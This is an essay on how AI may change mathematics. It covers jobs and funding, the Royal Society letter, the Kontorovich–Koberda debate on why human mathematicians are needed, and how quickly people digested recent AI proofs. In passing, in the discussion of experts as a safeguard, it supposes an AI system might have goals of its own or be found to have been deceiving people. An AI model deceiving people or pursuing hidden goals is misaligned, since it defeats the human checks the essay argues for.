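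Ken Ono had already moved to Axiom Math, which develops AI for mathematics, when he gave his warning at Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine, his audience of about 150 students, postdocs and professors reacted with anger and frustration and kept interrupting him with questions. Axiom benefits if people believe AI will transform mathematics, which is a reason to be cautious about his forecast but doesn't make it wrong.

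A few famous departures don't establish how many mathematicians are leaving for these companies. If many senior professors did leave, the effect on younger mathematicians would depend on whether universities refilled the posts. In the earlier illustration, another 100 departures a year to AI companies would raise the number of openings by a sixth if universities refilled every post. If universities left those posts empty, students would lose potential advisers and gain no openings.

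AI companies have also tried to involve mathematicians in planning the profession's future. In early August, OpenAI hosted about 40 people for a day in San Francisco, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. Tsimerman, who helped organize the meeting, said there was no consensus on what mathematicians wanted. Bubeck described several possible futures from the discussions. In one, hundreds of people might work with AI on a single problem, as software engineers do. In another, mathematicians might become more like museum curators and pick out the best of what AI finds. The first would probably need far more people than the second, so agreeing that mathematicians should adapt would not settle how many jobs there would be.

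### The letter to the Royal Society

On September 16, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking the Society to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency," according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). They were concerned about the danger to humanity, not jobs or funding. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* refers to AI's implications "for humanity and civilisation" and states that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies.

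In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) explained that mathematicians had a particular reason to speak up. People often suspect that AI companies exaggerate, but mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves. Tao supported the letter and published Green's post on his own blog, but he could not sign the letter because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

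*Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. The Society's most visible response was a meeting on October 29, which Ben Green organized with Jon Keating, also of Oxford. About 300 people attended at the Society's London headquarters, and more than 700 took part online. *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (Plus Maths, 2026) reports that Green opened the meeting by saying he saw the potential for a golden age, "but much of what we value is under threat."

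Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind. The conference did cover some professional questions that the letter had left aside, including publishing, recognition and the position of early-career researchers. The Society issued a summary on November 16. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on a blog by Richard DeMillo, includes the Society's description of the summary. The Society says it reflects "the range of views expressed" at the meeting, which does not amount to a commitment to pay for posts.

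### Recommendations and money

A week before the London meeting, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to agree on practical steps. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities and funding agencies prioritize training and funding for early-career mathematicians. It also urges departments to set up internships, joint appointments and flexible leave so that people can move between universities and other employers. It suggests that, for now, departments might accept research statements without future plans. This would help applicants who can't commit to three years of work on a problem because AI might soon solve it.

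The Harvard group also wants hiring committees to reward more kinds of work. Departments could start this without new money, but it would change who gets a post, not the number of posts. DeepTech reports that Germany's national mathematical society called on November 13 for better conditions for young researchers, who face the most pressure from evaluation. This call, like the Harvard report, is addressed to people who control budgets.

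Such statements may not reassure the people they are meant to help. DeepTech reports that more than half of survey respondents rated their departments' handling of AI poorly. One described a department that was angry in private but had committed to nothing, and said, "They don't know what to do." Another was tired of hearing tenured professors talk about the value of understanding, which did nothing to relieve the next generation's anxiety.

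Mathematics has received some new funding, but little of it seems to be for jobs. In mid-October the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic. It will pay for workshops, for checking AI-assisted results and for developing professional norms, and will give the researchers it supports access to models and computing. OpenAI has since expanded its offer of free access to as many as 200,000 researchers. This saves money for young mathematicians who have been paying for subscriptions themselves.

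DeepTech describes a complaint on Tao's blog that $15 million would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that the program would mainly help AI companies get their output digested. The estimate is about right, since the money would fund 75 two-year posts if a postdoc costs $100,000 a year with benefits and overheads. NCSES counted 1,238 postdocs in American mathematics and statistics in 2024. Checking AI's results could also provide work for young mathematicians if the program pays salaries for it, but not all of them would welcome the job. Several professors had already sent one survey respondent AI-generated proofs to check, and the respondent felt insulted at being treated as a "machine checker" instead of a collaborator.

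## Whether mathematicians would be needed if AI could solve every problem

Mathematicians will have work checking AI's proofs only as long as they do it better than AI or somebody insists on having a person do it. In a dialogue in October, Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University discussed what would be left for mathematicians if AI did everything better, without trying to predict how good AI will become. Kontorovich doesn't expect AI to make human help worthless in the foreseeable future, but he considers the possibility because doctoral students keep hearing that mathematics is "solved" and that they should leave while they can. He thinks this is bad advice even if AI really can solve everything.

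### Kontorovich's argument

The solved assumption is that AI alone can solve any problem that a human with AI can. Kontorovich compares this to chess tournaments between teams of one person and one computer. Once the computers were strong enough, a team tended to lose when its human overruled the machine. Koberda goes further and supposes that AI also explains its results better than any person, chooses better problems and runs its own research program faster. Kontorovich accepts all of this, and also grants that AI is a better and more patient teacher than humans and that government agencies, foundations and companies stop paying for research by humans.

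His argument then goes like this:

1. Most people who want to learn deep mathematics want to learn it from other people.
2. People who are capable of deep, extended thought live richer lives, on the whole, than people who aren't. (He means more fulfilling lives, whether or not they earn more.)
3. Studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to develop this ability.
4. Some people will therefore choose to study mathematics with human experts, and will pay tuition to do so.
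5. Universities, or whatever replaces them, will therefore employ experts, and will need new ones as the old ones retire.

Kontorovich calls the first three statements axioms because he believes them but can't derive them from anything more basic. The fourth step is the weakest. Even if mathematics is good for people, they will pay for it only if they know this, prefer it to other things that are good for them, and can afford it. American doctoral students, who study mathematics most deeply today, mostly pay no tuition and live on what they earn by teaching undergraduates. If outside funding ended, doctoral training would depend even more on students who take calculus because their degree requires it.

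### Human teachers and human company

Koberda's objection to the first premise is that an AI might "hack" people's social instincts and become better company than any human. Even people who dislike AI might feel that it understood them better than their friends did. Kontorovich replies that such an AI would suit people with enough drive to study alone with a machine. He expects a few of them, far from any university, to reach the highest levels of mathematics this way. But he thinks most people are "furless apes" who want to be around others and watch their peers struggle and succeed. As evidence, he says that children hated school on Zoom during the pandemic, even with live teachers, and that massive open online courses flopped.

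The Zoom example is weaker evidence than it looks. The children still had human teachers, and one of the main things they had lost was one another's company. This suggests that students want to learn together, which they could do without paying a professor, for example by meeting every week to study with an AI. Some students may even prefer a machine. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that students reluctant to ask a basic question in a crowded classroom may find it easier to ask AI in private. Trials of AI tutors usually measure how much students learn rather than whom they would prefer to learn from.

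Koberda suspects that human teaching will survive only if people deliberately protect it. Kontorovich thinks protection is unnecessary because people will want human teachers anyway. If Koberda is right, the number of teaching jobs depends on policy, which Kontorovich had hoped to leave out of the argument.

### Other ways to learn to think

Koberda also asks why anyone would choose mathematics in particular. He says much of the struggle of learning it is "unpleasant, inefficient, and sometimes even a waste of time." If AI has already found every path through the subject, people might prefer to develop their minds through philosophy, music or law. Kontorovich agrees that there are other ways to learn to think clearly, but calls mathematics a "pretty darn good one." He cites Abraham Lincoln, who studied Euclid to learn what it meant to demonstrate something.

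Lincoln is an awkward example, though. By his own account, he stayed at his father's house until he could prove any proposition in six books of Euclid, and he doesn't mention a teacher. If this helped him think, it supports the third premise but counts slightly against the first. Euclid is also school geometry, which a teacher without a doctorate can teach.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike tested a version of the third premise in the 1920s. He tested the general reasoning of more than 8,000 high school students twice, a year apart, and compared how much students who had taken different subjects improved. Their choice of subjects, which included geometry and Latin, made little difference. A year of high school is very different from a doctorate, so research training could still have the effect that Kontorovich describes. But mathematicians' clear thinking isn't good evidence of that effect,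 because people who think clearly may be more likely to become mathematicians.

The benefit also depends on students doing the work. Moradifam argues that mathematics has long built patience, attention and judgment because students had to struggle with it, and that they can now hand in correct solutions without struggling. Kontorovich accepts this and claims the benefit only for students who choose to do the exercises themselves. This restriction makes the third premise more plausible, but the premise then applies to fewer people.

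People can love mathematics and still not want to make a career of it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student describes being heartbroken about deciding to leave academia after graduating. The student denies leaving because of job security or because AI is better at mathematics, and says the profession is turning into "something I did not sign up for." Kontorovich's argument is mainly about demand for experts, but if many students felt this way, universities might have trouble finding human experts to hire.

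### If universities cut at the same time

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut replied to the student in *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, which the same blog published in 2026. He had already warned that mathematics was about to lose an entire generation, and he wants young people to stay and help change the field. But his answer to who is in charge of making the changes is that "no one is in charge, and we all are."

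Kontorovich thinks it helps that no single authority decides for everyone. When calculators arrived, some educators decided that children no longer needed to memorize times tables, and others disagreed. He believes the children who learned their tables did better. He expects universities to learn from one another's mistakes in the same way, as long as they don't all make cuts at once. Koberda replies that this argument depends heavily on the cuts not happening everywhere at the same time.

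The chance that every mathematics department closes depends heavily on whether universities decide independently. Suppose there are 100 departments, and each has a 90 percent chance of closing. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them close is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The mathematical tradition would almost certainly survive, though on average in only ten departments. But suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a shock so severe that every university closes its department in response. The chance of losing them all is then at least 20 percent.

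Universities face common pressures because they depend on the same federal agencies, compete for the same shrinking pool of high school graduates and read the same news about AI. Leykekhman mentions that Dartmouth is not accepting applications to its mathematics graduate program for 2027–28. The pause could have many causes, but it shows that a university can stop admitting students to a program without deciding to abolish mathematics.

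Kontorovich concedes that the harm from a bad decision may take decades to show. In the earlier illustration, ten years without hiring left nearly three quarters of the faculty. Thirty years would leave about 40 percent, most of them close to retirement. Universities could probably recover from a ten-year freeze, but after thirty years they would have few people left to train a new generation, and little time to do it.

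Other mathematicians take this danger seriously. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Gowers's fear of "the possible destruction of mathematical culture," which would leave no community of human experts. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. He thinks the way academic institutions work could then cause human understanding to stall, and that this may be the default outcome unless they adapt. He expects them to adapt, and believes human understanding can deepen even as new mathematics depends on it less.

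### Judging what machines tell us

Koberda thinks the case for mathematicians needs a different foundation. He proposes the axiom that people must keep a deep enough understanding of important subjects to evaluate what machines do. Kontorovich's second premise would then follow from it. Koberda (2026) gives two main reasons in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. First, experts are a backup, because they can question a machine's judgment and overrule it if necessary. Second, getting an answer from AI takes much less skill than judging it. Almost anyone can prompt an AI to write a sophisticated proof, but finding a subtle mistake in it may take years of training. He thinks a society that gets correct answers but can't question them has given up an essential part of governing itself.

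Under the solved assumption, however, AI is also better at finding mistakes, and a program such as Lean can check every step. Koberda answers that Lean shows only that a statement follows from certain assumptions, not why it does or what it means. Suppose an AI proves that a bridge will stand, and Lean accepts the proof, but the proof assumes that the wind never exceeds 100 kilometers an hour. Someone has to notice if winds at the site are stronger than that. Under the solved assumption an AI would notice, but people who can't follow the proof or the warning would have to trust the AI about both.

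Koberda's argument is therefore strongest when people have some reason not to trust the AI completely. The system might have goals of its own, or the company that runs it might profit from a particular answer. If everyone had good reason to trust the AI completely, experts would be less useful as a safeguard, although Koberda would still object to people depending on answers they couldn't examine. Avigad (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Future of Mathematics*, a talk meant to justify optimism about the subject. He argues that people need mathematics to use AI safely and to "retain agency over our actions and decisions."

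Koberda compares mathematicians to airline pilots, who remain essential even though autopilots do much of the flying. The comparison is also useful for thinking about jobs. In the 1950s, a long-distance airliner often carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Most now carry only the two pilots. Airlines still employ many pilots because people fly far more than they did then and regulations require two in the cockpit. No such rule protects mathematicians. If each important AI result needed only one expert to examine it, the number of jobs would depend on how many results people thought were worth examining.

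In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue that each generation should pass on its mathematical traditions, and the chance to take part in them, even if the subject could advance without people. They also propose a new kind of research, in which mathematicians would set up communities of AI systems with different languages, goals or standards of proof and study which mathematical ideas kept reappearing. This could provide plenty of interesting work for a while, but they acknowledge that it would not guarantee people a permanent role.

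People might also want to decide for themselves which mathematics is worth doing. Aaronson calls this mathematicians' "final stronghold" in his introduction to Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. Braverman objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because this turns mathematicians into spectators. An AI might be better at predicting which problems will be fruitful, but people wouldn't have to care about those problems. Still, a fairly small group could choose the problems, and some of its members might do so as a hobby.

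Kontorovich thinks mathematics has value only when people understand it. He asks who would pay the electric bill for a data center full of correct theorems that nobody read. Koberda points out that someone might, because an AI could use those theorems to develop technology that benefits people. A drug company, for example, might pay for mathematics that nobody understood if it led to a better drug.

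### Mathematicians as an intellectual reserve

Etingof and Gerovitch argue that society should keep mathematicians because nobody can foresee which expertise it will need most. They call the mathematical community an "intellectual reserve" and compare it to a fire department. Experts take years to train and stay at the frontier only by constantly working on it, so a country can't wait until it needs mathematicians before training them. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) makes the same point about whole mathematical cultures, which it says take generations to build.

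Training new mathematicians would take years, since an American doctorate in mathematics takes almost six even where there are professors to supervise it. But the emergency that would require a reserve of mathematicians is harder to imagine than a fire, and cities know roughly how often buildings catch fire. If AI could solve every problem, people would need the reserve only if they couldn't use AI or had stopped trusting it. A war or a cyberattack might cut off access, a company might withdraw its models, or investigators might discover that a widely used system had been deceiving people. These possibilities are serious enough to justify keeping some mathematicians in reserve, but they don't show how many.

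The AMS database that Borjas and Doran used divides mathematics into 63 fields. If the United States wanted 50 active experts in each, it would need 3,150 people, or about an eighth of the 25,875 full-time faculty in American mathematics and statistics departments in 2018. With 100 experts per field, it would need about a quarter. The figure of 50 is only a guess, and some fields would need many more people to stay healthy. Countries could also share a reserve of experts, so each would need fewer people.

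A reserve doesn't have to be made up of full-time professionals. About two thirds of American firefighters are volunteers. Mathematicians who work in finance or software might keep up their research in the evenings, but Etingof and Gerovitch emphasize constant practice, which suggests that this would often not be enough.

### Paying for a benefit that everyone shares

If a reserve of mathematicians protects a country, it protects everyone, including people who didn't pay for it. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Suppose a professor costs a university $150,000 a year, and the country gains $1 million a year from having that person available in an emergency, of which the university gets 1 percent, or $10,000. The post is an excellent investment for the country but a poor one for the university. Cities usually pay for fire protection through taxes because it also protects people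 whether or not they pay.

Kontorovich's argument avoids this problem because the students who pay tuition get the training themselves. He is trying to predict what individuals will freely choose, and doesn't think he has to persuade society of anything. Tuition could also pay for the reserve, since the people who teach could serve as the experts, but only if they have time for research. If universities relied on lecturers without research time, many of those lecturers would no longer be at the frontier of any field within a decade or two.

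This leaves governments as the most obvious source of money. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) calls on the US government to support every stage of a research career, from undergraduate programs to permanent jobs. It also proposes public institutions in which mathematicians and other experts would evaluate the most advanced AI systems. The second proposal is probably easier to fund, because a government that has to decide whether a system is safe needs such evaluations. The paper also appeals to rivalry: "China does not fund mathematicians out of sentiment." American mathematics expanded after 1958 partly because the government funded it to compete with the Soviet Union, so this appeal may be more persuasive in Washington than an argument about human understanding.

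So far, the government has moved in the other direction by proposing cuts to the NSF. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) criticizes mathematicians for talking too much about their feelings and too little about their material well-being. It describes them as an "army" that is "unorganized, fragmented," and urges them to go beyond the case for their work that they have relied on since the Second World War. They face the same difficulty as any group seeking a shared benefit, because each member gains from a successful campaign even if others do the campaigning.

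### Some demand and enough demand

Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, asks separately whether society needs mathematics and whether it will need mathematicians. A further question is how many it will need. Kontorovich argues against the claim that demand for mathematicians would disappear completely, which requires only that some people want to learn from human experts. He is probably right on this narrow point, since people pay to learn plenty of things that machines do better. But the profession needs demand to stay somewhere near its present level, and his premises don't imply that it will. He says he hopes for much greater demand than today, but he leaves this out of his argument and agrees that it would depend on how demand responds. Koberda remains "quite pessimistic" about whether institutions will support a thriving profession.

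The number of people who choose mathematics gives a rough idea of the gap. American universities award about 27,000 bachelor's degrees in mathematics and statistics a year. Suppose each of these graduates took 12 courses in the department, the average class had 20 students, and each professor taught four courses a year. The number of professors needed to teach them would be

27,000 × 12 ÷ (20 × 4) = 4,050.

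This is less than a sixth of the 2018 faculty. Smaller classes and graduate courses would raise the figure. But most of the remaining posts depend on service courses, and Kontorovich's first premise, about people who want to learn deep mathematics, doesn't apply to students who take those courses only because they have to.

Enrollment in a subject can fall sharply when students no longer have to take it, as happened with Latin. Around 1900, about half of American public high school students studied Latin, partly because many colleges required it for admission. Colleges gradually dropped the requirement. Public high schools had about 700,000 Latin students in 1962 and about 150,000 in 1976.

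The decline in colleges was slower. The Modern Language Association counted about 39,600 college students taking Latin in 1965 and about 24,900 in 2016. Over the same period, total college enrollment grew from about 5.9 million to nearly 20 million, so the share of students taking Latin fell from about one in 150 to about one in 800.

Kontorovich's argument fits Latin quite well. People still want to learn it, they usually learn it from other people, and its teachers have long claimed that it trains the mind. Universities still employ experts who train new ones. But if mathematics lost as large a share of its students as Latin did, and posts fell in proportion, fewer than 5,000 of the 25,875 would remain. The comparison is rough because the Latin figures count students rather than posts, and a small department may keep its professors when classes shrink.

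Latin declined because schools and colleges stopped requiring it, not because machines learned to translate it. Mathematics has a stronger claim to be required, since engineers and economists use it in their work. But if AI could solve every problem, it could do that mathematics for them. Engineering departments would then have to decide whether to trust a graduate who can't follow a calculation to approve a bridge. If they agreed with Koberda that people must be able to judge the output of machines, they would keep requiring mathematics, and that requirement would probably protect more jobs than demand from students who study it for its own sake.

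## What people gain from understanding a proof

Koberda wants people to be able to judge what machines produce, which takes more than a reliable report that a theorem is true. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes proof "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," and De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved," as many people say chess has been. Even if a machine settled every open question, people could still have no idea why the answers were right. Knowing that a theorem is true, being able to check its proof and understanding why it holds are different achievements, and a short puzzle shows how much they can differ.

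### Dominoes on a chessboard

A chessboard with two opposite corners cut off has 62 squares, but 31 dominoes can't cover them if each domino covers two neighboring squares. A computer could establish this by trying every arrangement, and anyone who trusts the program would then know that the statement is true.

The usual proof is much shorter. Neighboring squares have different colors, so every domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same color, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. To check it, you only have to confirm that neighbors differ in color, opposite corners match and the subtraction is right.

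Someone could check every step of a proof that dominoes can't exactly cover a checkered board with more squares of one color than the other, and still see only a list of true sentences. A person who understands the proof can explain it in their own words, perhaps by saying that each domino covers one square of each color, so the extra squares will always be left over.

They can also adapt the method to other problems, such as whether 21 straight tiles, each three squares long, can cover the 63 squares left when just one corner is cut off a full board. Two colors no longer help, but three do. If the diagonals are colored red, white and blue in rotation, starting from the missing corner, each tile covers one square of each color. But the board has 20 red squares, 22 white and 21 blue, so this covering is impossible too.

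Finally, they can see what fails when they drop a hypothesis. If the two missing squares have different colors, 31 squares of each color remain and the proof no longer rules out a covering. Ralph Gomory proved that a covering always exists in this case by drawing a closed path that visits every square once. Removing a black square and a white one leaves stretches of path that each have an even number of squares, so you can lay dominoes end to end along them.

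The computer search doesn't help with any of this. The coloring proof also covers a 100-by-100 board without further work, but someone who has only the search result for the ordinary chessboard learns nothing about the larger one.

### Thurston and the four-color theorem

Mathematicians argued over this difference for decades because of the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map on a flat sheet so that regions sharing a border have different colors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal mistake in it in 1890. But Heawood used Kempe's idea to prove that five colors are always enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on the same idea to prove the theorem in 1976. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. Kempe's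 proof is a good example of one that taught people something even though it was wrong.

Appel and Haken imagined the smallest map that needs a fifth color. They listed nearly 2,000 patterns of regions and showed that such a map must contain at least one of them. Then they showed that, whichever pattern it contains, some smaller map must also need a fifth color, which contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest. This last step took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

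The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by proof, because they were relying on something like an experiment. Defenders replied that people also make mistakes in long calculations, and that some theorems may have no short proof. Paul Halmos complained instead that he had learned almost nothing from the proof, and he compared the computer to an oracle.

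Later work addressed Tymoczko's concern better than Halmos's. A new team cut the list to 633 patterns in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. Hardly anyone now doubts the theorem. Mathematicians can explain the strategy and adapt it to other problems, but for the 633 patterns they have little explanation beyond a separate check of each one.

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that he thought the dispute showed people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. On this account, a theorem counts as progress to the extent that it helps people think better.

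Thurston cited his own career as evidence. In the 1970s he proved major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and some advised students to avoid it because they thought Thurston was using up its good problems. He insisted that plenty remained. He had assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, but he concluded that they wanted understanding more, along with theorems of their own to prove. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and that field grew.

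This is one man's memory of one field, but it is an uncomfortably close precedent for AI. A prover who was much faster than everyone else caused other mathematicians to leave a subject that still had problems to solve, even though he was a person who could give lectures and change his habits.

### Why mathematicians need concepts

Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medalist, thinks automation could change the ideas mathematicians use as well as how fast they prove things. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), he speculates about drastic changes to the subject's conceptual language. A concept such as "group" or "vector space" packs many ideas into one chunk that people can remember and pass on.

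Human limits influence which concepts people find useful. Venkatesh compares his own solution of a problem about whole numbers with one by AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind. Both solutions use remainders. Venkatesh divided by one prime number at a time, because remainders then obey most of the rules of school algebra and he could work in familiar ways. AlphaProof divided by a single number that was built from the problem's unknowns and usually isn't prime, so some of those rules fail. A trained number theorist can translate between the two arguments. But primes are central to Venkatesh's approach partly because they make the work easier for people, and the same may not be true for a machine.

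Machine proofs can be hard to follow even when they are short. The program OTTER proved that a single equation is enough to define a group, where textbooks usually use three or four rules. Its proof has about thirty lines, and Venkatesh challenges the reader to work out how to get from each line to the next. Breaking the proof into smaller steps makes each step clearer but the whole unmanageably long. Venkatesh writes that he could never use this definition in his course.

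He expects machines to compete with concepts, because both save people effort. For one paper, he and his colleagues built an elaborate theoretical framework to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the framework, but they wouldn't have built it if a machine could have found the sign. That would have been no loss to a reader who needed only the sign, but a reader with a related problem might have wanted the framework.

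Venkatesh also thinks mathematicians will come to value concepts partly for how well they help people communicate with machines. Today's mathematicians and those of the near future might then find each other almost unintelligible. However, he shows that something similar happened several times in twentieth-century algebra. In 1944 André Weil compared the spread of private mathematical languages to Babel, and later mathematicians had to translate his work into newer terms. Such changes are disorienting, but they reduce understanding only if nobody translates between the old terms and the new.

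### Does automation reduce understanding?

The fear that people will understand less can be set out as an argument:

1. Proofs carry understanding because people have to find them or study them.
2. AI removes the finding.
3. AI produces proofs faster than people can study them.
4. Therefore people will understand a smaller share of what has been proved.

The first premise is right, but most understanding comes from studying proofs rather than finding them, since almost everyone who understands a theorem learned it from somebody else. Finding proofs matters because it used to guarantee that at least one person understood most of a new proof and could start explaining it. Failed attempts also left useful methods behind. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require new mathematics, or a new connection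 between distant areas.

A little evidence suggests that people who let a machine explore a problem miss what they would have learned by exploring it themselves. Venkatesh cites the historian Stephanie Dick, who studied researchers at Argonne National Laboratory working with an early theorem prover called AURA. The researchers let AURA do the preliminary scratch work of trying cases and looking for patterns, and the insights they gained were about how the program behaved, not about the mathematical problem. This was only one group, using a program far weaker than today's.

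AI found most of OpenAI's October results. Alpöge guided Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but still couldn't explain all of it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway." By contrast, Buckmaster and Alpöge spent weeks reworking AI-written arguments for September's forced Euler proof, and Buckmaster could then explain the key ideas to Tao over the phone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities." So mathematicians who use AI can still understand the proofs they publish, but publishing a proof no longer requires understanding it.

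Whether AI produces results faster than people can study them depends on how long studying takes. *The Reader Number*, a commentary on one set of AI results, describes people with ten thousand hours of experience in mathematics who said they would need weeks to read each result. By contrast, rerunning a formal check takes almost no effort and requires no knowledge of the subject.

If each of the roughly 370 results in OpenAI's October release took four weeks to understand, one person would need nearly 30 years for all of them. That is only about 0.1% of the work that the 25,875 full-time faculty counted in 2018 do in a year. Suitable readers are in short supply, however, since a specialized result may have only a handful, and more than half of the early-career mathematicians surveyed this autumn didn't want digesting proofs to be their main creative work.

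Cost may be the greater obstacle. Four weeks of a postdoc's time, at $40,000 a year, costs about $3,100. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of an October result at $100 to $1,000. Reading a proof would therefore cost three to thirty times as much as producing it, and a company can produce more proofs without training anyone to read them. The third premise is probably true unless AI also makes proofs much quicker to understand. But leaving some results unread does little harm, because they aren't worth four weeks of anyone's time.

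### A smaller share of a larger total

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is only about a share. Let P be the number of proved results and U the number that people understand. Each year people digest d results and lose f, because those who understood them retire or die without passing them on. The share is U/P, but the total U changes by

d − f.

AI's output adds directly to P, the number of proved results. It affects U, the number people understand, only if it changes how many results people learn or stop understanding. The table uses invented numbers, starting from 100,000 proved results, of which people understand 80,000.

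| | Proved each year | Digested each year | Lost each year | Understood after ten years | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 77% |
| AI, with more study | 30,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 110,000 | 28% |
| AI, with less study | 30,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 70,000 | 18% |

The share of proofs that people understand falls sharply in both rows with AI. In the middle row, people still understand more than they would have without it. They understand less than they did at the start only in the last row. Thousands of unread proofs show that the share is falling, which almost nobody disputes. Showing that total understanding will fall requires evidence that people are understanding fewer proofs or that fields are losing their experts.

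Counting results is a crude measure, because one good theory can make hundreds of theorems easy to understand. The distinction still holds, though, and this year's best-known results give some early evidence of how quickly people come to understand AI's proofs.

### How quickly people digested three results

| Result | Who digested it | How long it took | Did AI help people digest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
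| Jacobian counterexample | Tao, then others | One day for Tao's first account; parts remain unexplained | Possibly |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Human experts | Weeks at most | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | Rubinstein, Sernau, Holtz and others | Unfinished after two weeks | Yes, a great deal |

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was the easiest to check. Alpöge announced it on July 20, and computer verifications appeared the same day, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They credit Akhil Mathew with prompting the question that led Claude Fable to it. The next day, Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He also discussed the counterexample with ChatGPT, according to a brief automated news summary, *Terrence Tao Discusses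 Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample with ChatGPT* (2026), but it is unclear how much this contributed to his account.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a tweet, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying out some polynomials, but it is harder to say why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, used some simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but could not explain their coefficients.

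The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in November in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. This all happened within the month, so people can understand an AI-written proof of a major conjecture soon after it is found.

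The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. Alpöge released a four-page announcement and 175,187 Lean files. According to Landymore, a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. But *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) soon gave readers an overview, dividing the argument into 14 components and describing one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps.

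The estimate gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over the prime numbers on certain long stretches. A zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would contradict that bound, so there are none. Zeros off the line would have to come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing this up almost immediately. He posted a 164-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026), on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day, written with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. He shows how the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis follows from the main estimate and two simpler estimates that he proves from published theorems. But he reduces the main estimate to thirteen further hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them.

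On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. They also published an edition of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater a week later to hear Thorne, a number theorist. On December 2, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gave a short derivation based on this earlier work, but it too leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved.

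After twelve days, specialists could explain the easier parts of the proof, but the hard part still existed mainly in Lean. Torres notes that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge is more optimistic and bets that most of the original argument is unnecessary. Sernau's version has 76,000 lines of code, compared with 17 million in the original, which supports Alpöge on the length, but the shorter version can be just as hard to understand.

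People probably take longer to digest most proofs than these cases suggest. Famous conjectures attract the world's best readers, and Tao won't write up every result from the October release. But the cases show that people can keep up with AI on some of the problems they care about most.

### Whether AI can do the explaining

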